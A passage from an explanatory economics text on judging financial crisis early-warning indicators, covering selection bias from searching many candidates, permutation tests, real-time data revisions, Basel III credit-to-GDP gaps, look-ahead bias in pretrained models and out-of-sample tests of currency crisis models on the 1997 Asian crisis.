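|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Broad money relative to reserves (growth) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Money multiplier | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
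| Output | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 1.59 | 0.46 |

The real exchange rate does well in every column, but share prices and output do not, although both were among the five indicators that Kaminsky and colleagues singled out for their track record. The ratio of 1.59 for share prices means that sharp falls were more common in calm months than before crises.

The change of countries can't explain this, because share prices did even worse when Berg and Pattillo used the original 20 countries. They could not match 14 of the 76 original crisis dates, and official statistics had since changed. Each team had also corrected errors in the raw data separately. Berg and Pattillo found that seemingly small revisions could strongly affect the results.

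Reinhart and colleagues took their stable ranking as a sign that the indicators would perform similarly in new countries. This is weak evidence, since 20 of their 25 countries were the original ones. El-Shagi and colleagues also found share prices informative, but they used a dataset from Kaminsky's later work. The favourable estimates therefore come from data that Kaminsky and her co-authors had assembled, and the unfavourable ones from Berg and Pattillo's reconstruction. We can't tell from the published ratios who was right, but it would be unwise to rely on an indicator that can rank near the top with one team's data and be useless with another's.

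The composite was informative in-sample but far from reliable. When Berg and Pattillo counted any estimated probability above 25% as an alarm, the composite caught 41% of pre-crisis months, and 63% of its alarms were false. Raising the cutoff to 50% reduced the share of false alarms to 44%, but the composite then caught only 9% of pre-crisis months. They also report from related work that the data mostly don't support a sharp threshold. If risk rises gradually, there is no true threshold, and the percentile the search selects will depend partly on chance.

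### How many worthless indicators will pass

Suppose a builder has 10 crises and takes one reading of each indicator before each crisis. A worthless indicator that signals 20% of the time will signal before two of them on average. The chance that it signals before at least five is

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 10) C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10−*k*) = 3.3%

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* crises out of 10. For a single indicator chosen in advance, five out of ten would be fairly good evidence. But if the builder tries 60 independent worthless candidates, about two of them will do this well (60 × 3.3%). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9672^60, or about 86%.

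The lucky candidate will have a detection rate of at least 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, so its noise-to-signal ratio will be 0.4 or lower. Berg and Pattillo's second-best indicator, the growth of broad money relative to reserves, scored 0.39. That score rests on 68 crises, though, and the number of crises makes an enormous difference:

| Number of crises | Chance that one worthless indicator catches at least half | Expected number among 60 | Chance of at least one among 60 |
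|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.0 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 0.16 | 14% |
| 40 | 0.002% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A sample of 68 crises is less safe than this count suggests, because the calculation treats each crisis as a separate trial and currency crises often come in waves. One global shock can push an indicator over its threshold in many countries just as their currencies fall. The European debt crisis, which Knedlik and von Schweinitz studied with 20 indicators for 11 countries, is the extreme case. Five countries had a crisis, all close to the end of the record, so statistically they are closer to one event than to five.

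### Hidden attempts

A builder who reports 15 candidate variables may have tried many more indicators. Each variable can enter as a level, a yearly change or a deviation from trend, with a lag of zero, six or twelve months and any of three thresholds. That makes 27 versions of each variable, or 405 in all. Alessi and Detken openly reported 89 indicators made from 18 variables in their study of asset price booms, which El-Shagi and colleagues re-examined. Other researchers try different versions informally and publish only the one that worked.

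Trying even two thresholds makes a worthless indicator more likely to pass. Suppose the builder with 10 crises accepts any indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.4 or lower. If 20% of readings signal a crisis, a worthless indicator must catch five crises to pass, and the chance of that is 3.3%. If a stricter threshold cuts signals to 10% of readings, it needs to catch only three, and the chance rises to 7%. A builder who tries both thresholds and keeps the better result will accept a worthless indicator 8.5% of the time. Among 60 worthless candidates, about five would then pass, compared with two if the builder used only the 20% threshold. A search for the lowest ratio tends to favour strict thresholds, where a few lucky hits are enough.

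The scoring rule can have a larger effect. Suppose each crisis has two yearly readings in its warning window, and the builder counts a crisis as predicted if either one signals. A worthless indicator that signals independently in 20% of years then has a 36% chance of predicting each crisis, and a 27% chance of predicting at least five out of ten. A builder who switches to this rule after a disappointing first result makes the test much easier to pass.

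Researchers sometimes narrow the list of indicators before they fit a regression. O'Brien and Wosser, in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, chose their variables partly by noise-to-signal ratios in 27 developed economies. This is sensible, but a significance test on the final regression alone would not account for the earlier selection.

However, many of the 405 versions are nearly the same series, so they are not 405 independent attempts. Correlation between candidates doesn't change the expected number of lucky passes, but it makes them occur in clusters. If the 60 candidates were 12 different series with five identical versions each, the builder would still expect two passes on average. The chance of at least one pass would fall from 86% to 33%, but when one version passed, its four copies would pass too. The builder might then count five versions of credit growth as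 five pieces of evidence instead of one.

El-Shagi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the asset price study. They could rebuild 50 of the 89 indicators, and 17 of those were individually significant at the 0.1% level. But versions of just four variables (housing investment, total investment, consumption and GDP) made up 61% of the usefulness-weighted composite. The extra transformations added little to the composite's significance.

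### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to use theory to choose a short list of indicators before anyone looks at the scores. With five independent worthless candidates instead of 60, the chance that at least one catches five of the ten crises drops from 86% to 15%. But a short list may omit something important. The models from before the Asian crisis that Berg and Pattillo tested, for example, omitted the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves.

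Someone building an indicator can log every attempt, writing down each variable, transformation, lag, threshold, warning window and crisis definition before trying it, and keeping the failures. Readers can then see whether the chosen indicator came from 15 attempts or 400. But the log can't include what earlier researchers tried on the same crises. If someone picks the real exchange rate today because it did well in Kaminsky's work, the log shows one attempt and omits all the attempts in her search.

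Penalised estimation keeps the long list and makes each indicator pay for its place in the model. An ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients β that give the highest log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the known crises. A common penalised version, the lasso, instead maximises

log-likelihood − λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

The lasso gives a coefficient of zero to any indicator that improves the fit by less than its penalty. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of useful indicators, so the model will understate their effect. Researchers have to choose λ, the weight on the penalty, usually by testing different values on crises left out of the estimation, and with ten crises there are few to leave out. When two indicators are nearly the same, a trivial change in the data can determine which one stays in the model.

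Thresholds have a remedy of their own. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers’ Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, show that choosing the threshold that works best on known crises exaggerates in-sample performance and tends to worsen performance on new ones. They propose setting it from the costs of the two errors. Let a missed crisis cost μ and a false alarm cost 1 − μ, and let *p* be the estimated probability of a crisis. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*μ, and signalling has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)(1 − μ). Signalling is cheaper when

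*p* > 1 − μ

If missing a crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, the weight μ on missed crises is 0.8 and the official should act on any probability above 20%. This threshold isn't estimated from crisis data, so it doesn't change when new data arrive. Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested the rule on two published crisis models and on simulated data, and it did at least as well as the optimised thresholds on new cases. It requires a model whose probabilities are about right, and officials who will say in advance how much worse a missed crisis would be than a false alarm.

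### Shuffling the crisis dates

A permutation test measures how much of a good score the search itself could have produced. The builder leaves the indicators as they are, moves the crises to random dates and runs the entire search again on this false history. Any success must now be luck. After many repetitions, the builder calculates

*p*-value = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real history) / (1 + number of shuffles)

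A test that shuffles the crisis dates must repeat the whole search in each shuffle. Suppose the best of 60 independent candidates caught five of ten crises. If the builder rescores only that winner, it will catch at least five in about 3.3% of shuffles, which makes the original result look significant. If the builder searches all 60 candidates again each time, the best of them will catch at least five in about 86% of shuffles. The winner would have to catch seven of the ten crises for the best candidate to match it in only about 5% of shuffles.

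The shuffle also has to keep consecutive months together. An overvalued currency can stay overvalued for years, so a single long spell of signals may cover all 24 months of a warning window by luck. If the builder scatters the 24 pre-crisis months one by one, a worthless indicator that signals 20% of the time will nearly always signal in about five of them and almost never in all 24, so the real result will look far more impressive than it is.

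When crisis dates are shuffled, crises that struck together must also stay together. Suppose ten countries all had a crisis in the same year, and a global indicator such as US interest rates signals in 20% of years. The indicator will catch either all ten crises or none, and its chance of catching all ten by luck is 20%. If the shuffle gives each country a separate date with an independent reading of the indicator, that chance appears to be about 1 in 10 million.

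El-Shagi and colleagues built a test of this kind, using 10,000 artificial crisis histories. For currency and banking crises, they cut the calendar into 12-month blocks, each covering all the countries, and drew blocks at random to make each history. Because a block could be drawn more than once, this is strictly a bootstrap rather than a permutation. They then randomly reassigned the histories among the countries, so that a country with many real crises would not always have many artificial ones. For each artificial history, they searched again for the thresholds and recalculated the weights.

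| Type of crisis | Composite chosen by usefulness | Composite chosen by noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | *p* below 0.001 | *p* = 0.003 |
| Banking crises | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.22 |
| Costly asset price booms | *p* = 0.010 | *p* = 0.016 |
| European debt crises | *p* below 0.001 | *p* = 0.11 |

The currency results support the signals approach, since thresholds and weights fitted to random dates rarely do as well. The evidence for the banking composite is weaker when thresholds are chosen using the noise-to-signal ratio, because about 22% of the artificial histories gave an equally good score.

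Blocks did not suit every type of crisis. Asset price booms last for several quarters, and cutting the calendar into blocks would make too many of them start or stop in the same quarter. El-Shagi and colleagues therefore generated new booms from the observed chance that one starts or continues, given how many other countries are having one. The European debt crises came in a single wave, and a 13-year record has only 13 positions for a one-year block, so a *p*-value could hardly fall below 8%. The researchers left those crises in place and simulated the indicators instead, keeping each one's persistence and its shared movement across countries. Foreign assets looked useful on the original score but did worse than most of the simulated series. The indicator reflected lasting differences between the countries rather than changes that preceded the crises.

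These tests repeat the search for thresholds and weights but not the earlier choice of variables, transformations and warning windows, so the *p*-values are probably somewhat too favourable. A fuller test requires both the log and the data for every discarded candidate, and few studies keep those data.

### Theory written after the crises

A sceptic could object that choosing indicators by theory does not prevent look-ahead bias, because economists write their theories after the crises. Kaminsky's own review of the literature supports this objection. Latin American crises of the late 1970s inspired the first models, in which a government prints money to cover its deficits until its reserves run out. After the European crises of 1992–93, economists built models in which a government stops defending its exchange rate because doing so would put too many people out of work. Banking troubles in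 Latin America, the Nordic countries and Mexico led economists to model how bank failures can cause a currency crisis.

The crisis that inspired a theory can't count as evidence for the theory's indicator, as with the Asian crisis and the debt ratio. But a theory does restrict the search for indicators in ways that a collection of data series doesn't. The printing-money model, for example, implies that deficits come first, then the loss of reserves and then the crash. A worthless indicator can match a few crisis dates by luck, but it is less likely to fit that whole sequence across many countries.

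Theory guards against selection bias only if it predicts which way an indicator will move before a crisis. The gap between lending and deposit rates, for example, might widen because loans are going bad, or narrow because banks raise deposit rates to keep their customers. A builder who accepts either direction gives the indicator two chances to fit the past crises. Reinhart and colleagues noticed that theory was least clear about some of their weakest indicators, although they said so after seeing the scores.

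The builder can also record when each theory appeared and which crises prompted it, and then count only the other crises as tests of it. For a model from 1979, that leaves the crises of the 1980s and 1990s. A builder working in 1996 with a model prompted by the European crises of 1992–93 would have had little more to test it on than Mexico's crisis and its spread to other countries.

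## Using only what was known at the time

Even a carefully chosen indicator can get an unfair test, because the data on file today differ from the data people had before the crisis. Later information commonly gets into a test in five ways, and each needs its own check.

| Leak | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Revised figures | Testing a 2012 signal on 2015 data | Use the data vintage from the date being tested |
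| Publication delays | Using first-quarter GDP in March | Date each figure by its release |
| Trends and percentiles from the whole period | Measuring a boom against an average that includes the bust | Recalculate them at every date from earlier data only |
| Outcomes not yet known | Marking last month as tranquil | End the estimation data one warning window before the test date |
| Indexes changed after a miss | Scoring an index that gained a component after the crisis | Use the index as published, with its old components and weights |

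### Revised figures and late figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises US GDP figures for years after first publishing them. It releases a first estimate one month after a quarter ends, updates it in each of the next two months, and changes it again in three annual revisions. A comprehensive revision about every five years can change the whole history. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) describe this timetable in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* because they needed GDP to measure Americans' borrowing relative to their income. The credit figures come out about two and a half months after the quarter ends.

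Suppose a crisis begins in May and the first-quarter ratio of credit to GDP turns out to be above its threshold. A supervisor who waits for the third GDP estimate can't calculate that ratio until the end of June. A test that dates the ratio to March would count it as a warning, although the supervisor couldn't have seen it before the crisis.

Testers can allow for publication delays by lagging each series by its usual delay. Alessi and Detken did this in their study of asset price booms and called the result "quasi real time". The method still uses revised figures, as Boonman and colleagues point out, and Alessi and Detken warned that variables such as GDP might do worse with the figures first published.

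Only archived vintages solve that problem, and they are scarce. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has GDP vintages going back to the late 1940s, but Edge and Meisenzahl could get electronic vintages of US credit data only from 1995. For many emerging economies, early estimates aren't public.

Boonman and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which data revisions affected a model's results. Gunther and Moore (2003), in *Early Warning Models in real time*, found that a banking model for 1996–98 did better with data from May 2000 than with the first releases. Reagle and Salvatore (2005), in *Robustness of forecasting financial crises in emerging market economies with data revisions*, estimated a model of the Asian crisis for 54 economies three times, using the World Bank's 1996 data as first published, then the 1999 and 2004 updates. The model's estimates changed significantly.

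### Currency crisis models with early data

Boonman and colleagues tested currency crisis models on Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Venezuela, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Russia. They estimated the models on data from 1990–2009, when there were 17 crises, and used them to predict 2010–2014, when there were seven more. They made each set of predictions twice, once with data as they stood in June 2015 and once with early forecasts of the same figures. Most of these forecasts were published in January of the year they covered.

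The signals approach used two indicators. One was the current account balance relative to GDP, which mainly reflects trade with other countries. The other was the change in import cover, the number of months of imports that a country's reserves could pay for. The logistic regression combined these with other variables and signalled a crisis when its estimated probability exceeded 50%.

| Test | Crises caught, 2015 data | Crises caught, early data | False alarms, 2015 data | False alarms, early data |
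|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import cover, strict threshold | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Import cover, loose threshold | 6 | 4 | 19 | 17 |
| Current account, strict threshold | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Current account, loose threshold | 5 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The counts are out of six crises instead of seven, apparently because the scoring merges Argentina's crises of 2013 and 2014.

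Four of the five tests caught fewer crises with early data than with revised data. But in the regression, using early data also removed most of the false alarms, so precision rose from 31% to 60% and the noise-to-signal ratio fell from 0.57 to 0.17. Boonman and colleagues still prefer the result with revised data because they consider missed crises more costly than false alarms, and they cite usefulness scores of 0.80 for revised data and 0.73 for early data. Those scores can't be right, since usefulness as they define it never exceeds 0.5. Recalculating from their counts gives 0.18 for revised data and 0.21 for early data when missed crises and false alarms have equal weight. When the weight on missed crises rises to 0.6, revised data score higher, at 0.11 compared with 0.07.

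The country results help explain the difference. The early data generally produced lower crisis probabilities, which were more accurate for the three countries that had no crisis and less accurate for the five that did. Boonman and colleagues suggest that consensus forecasts smooth out the extreme readings that a warning indicator needs.

The timing of the forecasts probably makes the test overstate how much accuracy is lost by using early data. The models use one year's indicators to predict a crisis in the next, and by the end of 2010 an official would have known more about 2010 than forecasters did that January. However, the regression had no early figures for six variables, including government debt and domestic credit, and used revised ones throughout, which makes the test understate the loss. With so few crises, the exact scores don't mean much.

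### How a later bust makes a boom look bigger

A test can use hindsight even when its figures are never revised, if the tester compares them with a trend. Suppose credit relative to GDP runs 100, 100, 100, 110, 120 and 130 over six years, then falls to 90, 80 and 80. The simplest trend is an average, which the tester can take over the years to date or over all nine years.

| Year | Credit relative to GDP | Distance from average to date | Distance from nine-year average |
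|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 14 | 19 |
| 6 | 130 | 20 | 29 |
| 7 | 90 | −17 | −11 |

In year six the average to date is 110, so credit is 20 above trend. The nine-year average is about 101 because it includes the bust, which puts credit in year six 29 above trend. With a threshold of 25, the indicator signals just before the crash only if the trend is calculated in hindsight, after the crash itself has lowered it.

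Later data can also erase a signal. If credit had continued to 140, 150 and 160, the nine-year average would be about 123 and year six would be only 7 above it. An official using the average to date and a threshold of 15 would have raised an alarm in year six, but a later analyst using the nine-year average would call it false. The same problem affects thresholds set at a percentile of all readings and crisis definitions that use the whole sample.

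### The US credit gap

This problem affects the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the distance between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. Under Basel III, the international bank rules that regulators agreed after the 2007–09 crisis, supervisors can make banks build up extra capital during credit booms, and the gap is their main guide. The suggested requirement starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rises to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points.

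The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If *y* is the credit ratio and *g* the trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

Σ (*y*ₜ − *g*ₜ)² + λ Σ [(*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁) − (*g*ₜ₋₁ − *g*ₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ gives a smoother trend, and an infinite one gives a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. Basel III uses 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles.

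In the middle of a record, the filter can use data from before and after a date. At the end it has only past data, so the most recent trend estimates can change considerably as new quarters arrive. A two-sided filter runs once over the whole record. Basel III prescribes a one-sided filter, which runs again each quarter on the data to date and keeps only the last point. In the nine-year example, the average to date corresponds to the one-sided filter.

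Edge and Meisenzahl measured how much hindsight changes the US gap. They calculated it from the data available at each date, then from the final revised data up to each date, and finally from all the revised data to 2010. The first two versions differed from the third by similar amounts. Since the second already used revised data, revisions could not be the main cause. Most of the change came from estimating the trend at the end of the sample.

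They found revisions "as large as the gap itself" for the range of trend methods they tried, according to the abstract of their September 2011 version. With the Basel III setting, the revisions from 1980 to 2010 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the gap. The early and final gaps had opposite signs in 27% of quarters.

To see what this would mean for policy, they counted a signal whenever the gap was in the highest 10% of its history. The early gap signalled in 91% of the quarters that the final gap flagged, but only 40% of the early gap's signals also appeared in the final version. A year after a signal, when banks would have had to finish raising the capital, only 62% of signals remained.

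Several trend methods gave signals in 1999, 2001 and 2003 that later disappeared. This was partly because GDP falls sooner than credit in a recession, which raises the credit-to-GDP ratio even without new borrowing. Replacing GDP with an estimate of the economy's potential output removed some of the signals from 2001 to 2003 but added others in 1999 and 2000.

Acting on false signals like these could have reduced lending unnecessarily. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that raising capital requirements by two percentage points at the end of 2001, just as a recession was ending, would have cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. The upper figure applies if banks had also added a safety margin of their own. The effect on interest rates would probably have been small.

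### Evidence from 43 countries

A one-sided gap has no look-ahead bias from the trend, because each value uses only data up to its own date. But recalculating a quarter's gap later will give a different number. Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, measured these differences in 43 countries. She used the latest version of the data, cut off at successive dates, so her results exclude data revisions.

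The sign of the gap changed between the first estimate and later ones 37% of the time. When the implied capital requirement changed, the average change was 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, which is large for a requirement with a maximum of 2.5%. In Belgium, the first estimates implied that banks needed extra capital from the mid-1990s to 2005, but later estimates put credit well below trend in those years. Brazil had a similar reversal for the decade after 2008.

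Quast found that many such revisions continued for decades, whereas economists had usually expected them to settle within about three years. The estimate of the British gap for the end of 1995 started at about −4 points, rose to about 1 as new data arrived, and then drifted back towards −4. Comparing only the first and last estimates would have made the gap look very reliable.

Quast argues that the revisions occur because credit ratios behave like a random walk, a series in which each step starts from the last value and there is no fixed trend to return to. Fitting a nearly straight line to such a series produces cycles that depend on the length of the sample. In her simulations, the revisions eventually reached 88% of a typical gap when the series was a random walk, but only 17% when it had a straight-line trend.

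Quast proposes using the change in the credit ratio over two years instead. In the nine-year example, the year-six reading would be 130 − 110 = 20, whatever happened afterwards. For the United States, this measure moves much like the Basel III gap, and it would have signalled before both banking crises in her US data. But she chose it for its stability and its resemblance to the existing gap, and she doesn't claim it is the best predictor of crises.

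### Judging the gap by its forecasts

A supervisor could accept all this evidence and still use the gap. If high first estimates tend to come before banking crises, they are useful warnings even if they are later revised down. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) defend the gap on this basis in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, judging it by how well it predicts crises rather than by how much it is later revised.

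This seems right but incomplete. A gap permanently set to zero would never need revising, but it would be useless. Edge and Meisenzahl found the smallest revisions with a straight-line trend but didn't recommend it, because it probably doesn't fit how credit behaves. They also called a signal false when the final gap was low, whether or not a crisis followed. Their mid-2003 signal came more than four years before the US banking crisis, so it is a false alarm with a two-year warning window and a correct warning with a five-year one. The later estimate of the trend doesn't change either result.

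The defence works only if the builder also sets the threshold from first estimates. In the nine-year example, a threshold of 15 on the average to date gives a signal in year six. A builder who studied distances from the nine-year average might choose 25 instead, and an official who applied that threshold at the time would get no signal.

The gap also needs a good forecasting record on crises that did not influence its design. According to Quast, the Basel III gap appears to work well for the United States partly because its designers had US crises in mind. She also cites a 2017 European Central Bank analysis, which found that the gap's good record came from in-sample tests and its out-of-sample record was less clear. Revisions still matter to a supervisor who has to explain to banks why last year's warning has disappeared.

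### Outcomes nobody knows yet

Even with the right data vintages and a one-sided trend, a modeller has to wait for a month's warning window to close before using that month in estimation. For a model estimated as of April 1997, Berg and Pattillo used data only up to April 1995, because the 24-month window for May 1995 would not close until May 1997.

Thailand's crisis began in July 1997, so the months from July 1995 onwards were pre-crisis months. A modeller in April 1997 who marked every recent month as tranquil would have mislabelled 22 months for Thailand, from July 1995 to April 1997. If an indicator had been signalling throughout, the modeller would have recorded 22 false alarms and might have dropped the indicator.

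The cut-off has to be the same for every country, even when the outcome of some later months is already known. If one country had a crisis in January 1997, the modeller would know at once that the 24 months before it were pre-crisis. But for countries without a crisis, every month after April 1995 would still be undecided. Keeping the known months and dropping the undecided ones would leave only pre-crisis months in the record for May 1995 to December 1996, so any indicator would have perfect precision over that period.

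The drawback is that data from recent crises enter the model late, and longer warning windows lengthen the delay. With a five-year window, a modeller in April 1997 would have to discard every reading after April 1992, including those from the last two and a half years before Mexico's crisis.

### An index repaired after it failed

A composite index can contain hindsight even if every series in it uses the figures first published. Suppose an index averages five series and signals when the average falls by at least 2%. Before a recession, four of the series fall by 2% but the fifth rises by 3%, so the average falls by only 1% and the index misses the recession. Its managers later replace the fifth series with one that fell by 4% and recalculate the index for earlier years. The new version shows a fall of 2.4% before the recession, so anyone who downloads it will see a warning that the index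 did not give at the time.

The best-known real example is the US composite leading index, which combined series such as new factory orders, building permits and share prices to anticipate turns in the economy. The Commerce Department, which published the index, revised the underlying data and occasionally changed the components and their weights. With each new version, it applied these changes to the index's past values as well.

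In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) forecast industrial production using the index as it had appeared at each date. Their forecasts were substantially worse than those in earlier tests that used the revised index. Lagging the revised index by a month or two would not have revealed this, because the lagged series would still contain components chosen after the forecast date.

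Anyone who runs an index can make an honest test possible by keeping every published edition, with its components, weights and dates of change. A tester can then score each version only from the date it came into use. Improving an index after a miss is fine, provided that the miss stays in its record.

### Models trained on the future

Pretrained models, which developers fit to a large body of data before users apply them to new tasks, introduce a leak that is harder to see. A researcher might give a language model only the figures available for Thailand in 1996 and ask how likely a currency crisis is. If the model's training text included accounts of the 1997 crisis, its answer may depend on them. Removing later figures from the question doesn't remove them from the training data, so a tester has to check the last date in both the input and the training data.

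Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, tested how much the second date matters for forecasts of stock market returns. They used five types of numerical forecasting model, which learn from series of past returns instead of text. Each type had a separate version for each successive year, trained on data up to the end of that year. The forecasts covered the United States and 13 other markets, one to twelve months ahead.

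Four versions of the model made each forecast from the same past returns. The fair version's training data ended the year before the forecast period began. The other three versions had training data running to the end of the year in which the period began, or one or two years beyond. If knowledge of the future helped, these three should have done better than the fair version.

With models trained on US returns, the average squared error of the three later versions for the US market was higher than the fair version's in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median difference was 5.9% of the error from a simple benchmark, the average of past returns. Chen and colleagues also checked whether newer versions were worse in general. A one-year update that included only past data reduced the error by 0.7 points on the same scale, but the first update to include data from the forecast year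 raised it by 5.7 points.

The result depended on the models' training data. For the US market, adding returns from other countries turned the median effect into a gain of 1.4 points for the later versions. Adding a further set of financial series turned it back into a loss of 3.6 points.

Some simple algebra shows how a model can use future data and still forecast badly. Let *e* be the fair forecast's error, meaning the actual return minus the forecast, and let *D* be the amount by which the later version changes the forecast. The improvement in squared error is

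*e*² − (*e* − *D*)² = 2*eD* − *D*²

If the fair forecast is 2 points too low, raising it by 1 point reduces the squared error by 3. Raising it by 5 points makes it 3 points too high and increases the squared error by 5. Under US training, the later versions changed the forecasts substantially, but the changes usually didn't match the original errors well enough to help.

So training a model on data from after the forecast date doesn't always inflate its score. Chen and colleagues state that the test is still invalid, because the forecast uses information from after its date. Their result is also little evidence of whether a language model can recall a famous crisis. Monthly stock returns are very noisy, and a model trained on thousands of return series may retain little about any particular month, whereas a widely reported crisis may appear in the training text many times. Chen and colleagues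 also cite mixed results from other studies of financial language models, including one that found look-ahead did improve scores.

Training with a dated cut-off fixes the most direct part of the problem. If the training data really end in December 1996, the model can't have learned from them what happened in Thailand the following July. The cut-off has to cover related material too, because returns in one market can carry information about another. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the versions trained only on US returns had no training data from the other 13 markets, but US returns from the forecast period could still reflect the same global shocks.

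Ending the training data at a historical date puts only part of the forecasting method back in the past. Chen and colleagues note that neither the design of their models nor the trained versions existed on the historical dates. A researcher today also chooses the model, the question and the crises to test while knowing how those crises turned out. If the training data contain later revisions of old statistics, data that end in December 1996 still differ from the figures people saw that month.

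## Testing currency crisis models on crises that came later

Researchers can't forget how a past crisis turned out, but they can test a model designed before it happened. Economists had proposed several currency crisis models in the years before the Asian crisis of 1997, so researchers could test them on that crisis. Berg and Pattillo examined how much three of these models would have helped someone using them in late 1996.

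They first reproduced each model's published results as closely as they could. They then re-estimated it with data up to the end of 1996, or up to April 1995 for the signals approach, and compared its forecasts with what happened in 1997. To compare the three models fairly, they also used a common set of 23 emerging economies.

The test still involved some hindsight. Berg and Pattillo picked the models partly because they had fitted earlier crises well and seemed applicable to 1997, which should have favoured the models. They also used the revised data available when they wrote, instead of the data available in late 1996.

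### The signals approach

The forecasts from the signals approach cover 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996. The model raised an alarm when its estimated probability of a crisis within 24 months was above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The model caught 25% of the pre-crisis observations. A crisis followed 31 of its 83 alarms (37%), compared with about 22 if the alarms had fallen at random.

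The model would have been little help to an official in 1996. A crisis followed 24% of the observations without an alarm, close to the average risk of 27%, so the absence of an alarm gave little reassurance. With the cutoff at 50%, five of the six alarms were correct, but the model missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis observations.

The model performed worse on the new crises by the other measures, even though its precision was 37% both in-sample and on the new crises.

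| Measure | In-sample, 1970 to April 1995 | Out-of-sample, May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 41% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 15% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Base rate | 18% | 27% |
| Precision | 37% | 37% |

The model got worse at telling pre-crisis months from tranquil ones, but crises became more common, which made any alarm more likely to be right. The two changes happened to cancel out. If the base rate had stayed at 18%, the out-of-sample noise-to-signal ratio would have given a precision of only 26%.

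Berg and Pattillo tested the hypothesis that the alarms were uninformative and got a *p*-value of 0.014. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 460 observations as independent. A model that gives no alarm 22 months before a crisis will probably give none at 21 months either. One country can contribute at most 20 pre-crisis months, so the 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven crises.

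Berg and Coke (2004), in *Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits*, measured this problem in a regression model of currency crises. They simulated 500 datasets and compared the usual standard errors with how much the estimates actually varied. The true variation was about 50% larger than the usual standard errors for the indicator that changed fastest, and more than four times as large for the slowest ones. These factors don't carry over exactly to a table of alarms. A *p*-value of 0.014 means the result is about 2.5 standard errors from the value expected by chance. If the true standard error were twice as large, the *p*-value would be about 0.22.

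### A ranking that missed Thailand

Berg and Pattillo also checked whether the model identified the right countries, regardless of timing. They ranked the 23 countries by average estimated probability in 1996 and compared this with a ranking by the peak of the pressure index in 1997. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship, was 0.54. The forecasts explained 28% of the variation in the actual rankings. The *p*-value was 0.007. Overlapping months don't inflate the result because each country counts only once.

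The ranking was still badly wrong about some of the countries that mattered most.

| Country | Actual rank in 1997 | Forecast rank | Forecast rank with two added variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Throughout 1996 the estimated risk of a crisis stayed below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia, and also in Argentina and Mexico, which did not have one. Much of the correlation between predicted and actual rankings came from less dramatic cases such as Chile, Sri Lanka and Uruguay, which the model placed within two places of their actual ranks.

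Brazil and the Philippines, the two countries at the top of the forecast, are harder to judge than they appear in the table. Their estimated risk was consistently above 30% in 1996, and Berg and Pattillo counted both as countries without a crisis. But Reinhart and colleagues list the Philippines among the countries that had a currency or banking crisis in 1997–98, and they date Brazil's full crisis to 1999, just after the 24-month window for 1996 had closed. If the Philippines' twelve alarms in 1996 had counted as correct, precision would have risen from 37% to 52%.

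When Berg and Pattillo added the current account balance and the level of broad money relative to reserves, the correlation rose to 0.60 and the detection rate at the 25% cutoff rose to 32% (last column of the table). Economists had widely recommended both variables before 1997, but Berg and Pattillo knew about the Asian crisis when they chose them, and they acknowledged that this departed from a pure out-of-sample test.

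Furman and Stiglitz (1998) ran a similar exercise in *Economic Crises: Evidence and Insights from East Asia* and were less impressed. They noted many false alarms and also questioned the successes, because the signals approach compares each country with its own past. A modest appreciation therefore looks extreme in countries with calm histories, such as the Asian economies. Berg and Pattillo replied that the model had not overpredicted crises in calm countries in-sample. They added that a departure from a country's own norm can be informative, just as a doctor may learn more from a patient's weight loss than from a standard weight chart. The rankings are also evidence against the objection, since a strong bias towards calm Asian economies should have ranked Thailand and Indonesia much higher.

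### Two models that did no better than guessing

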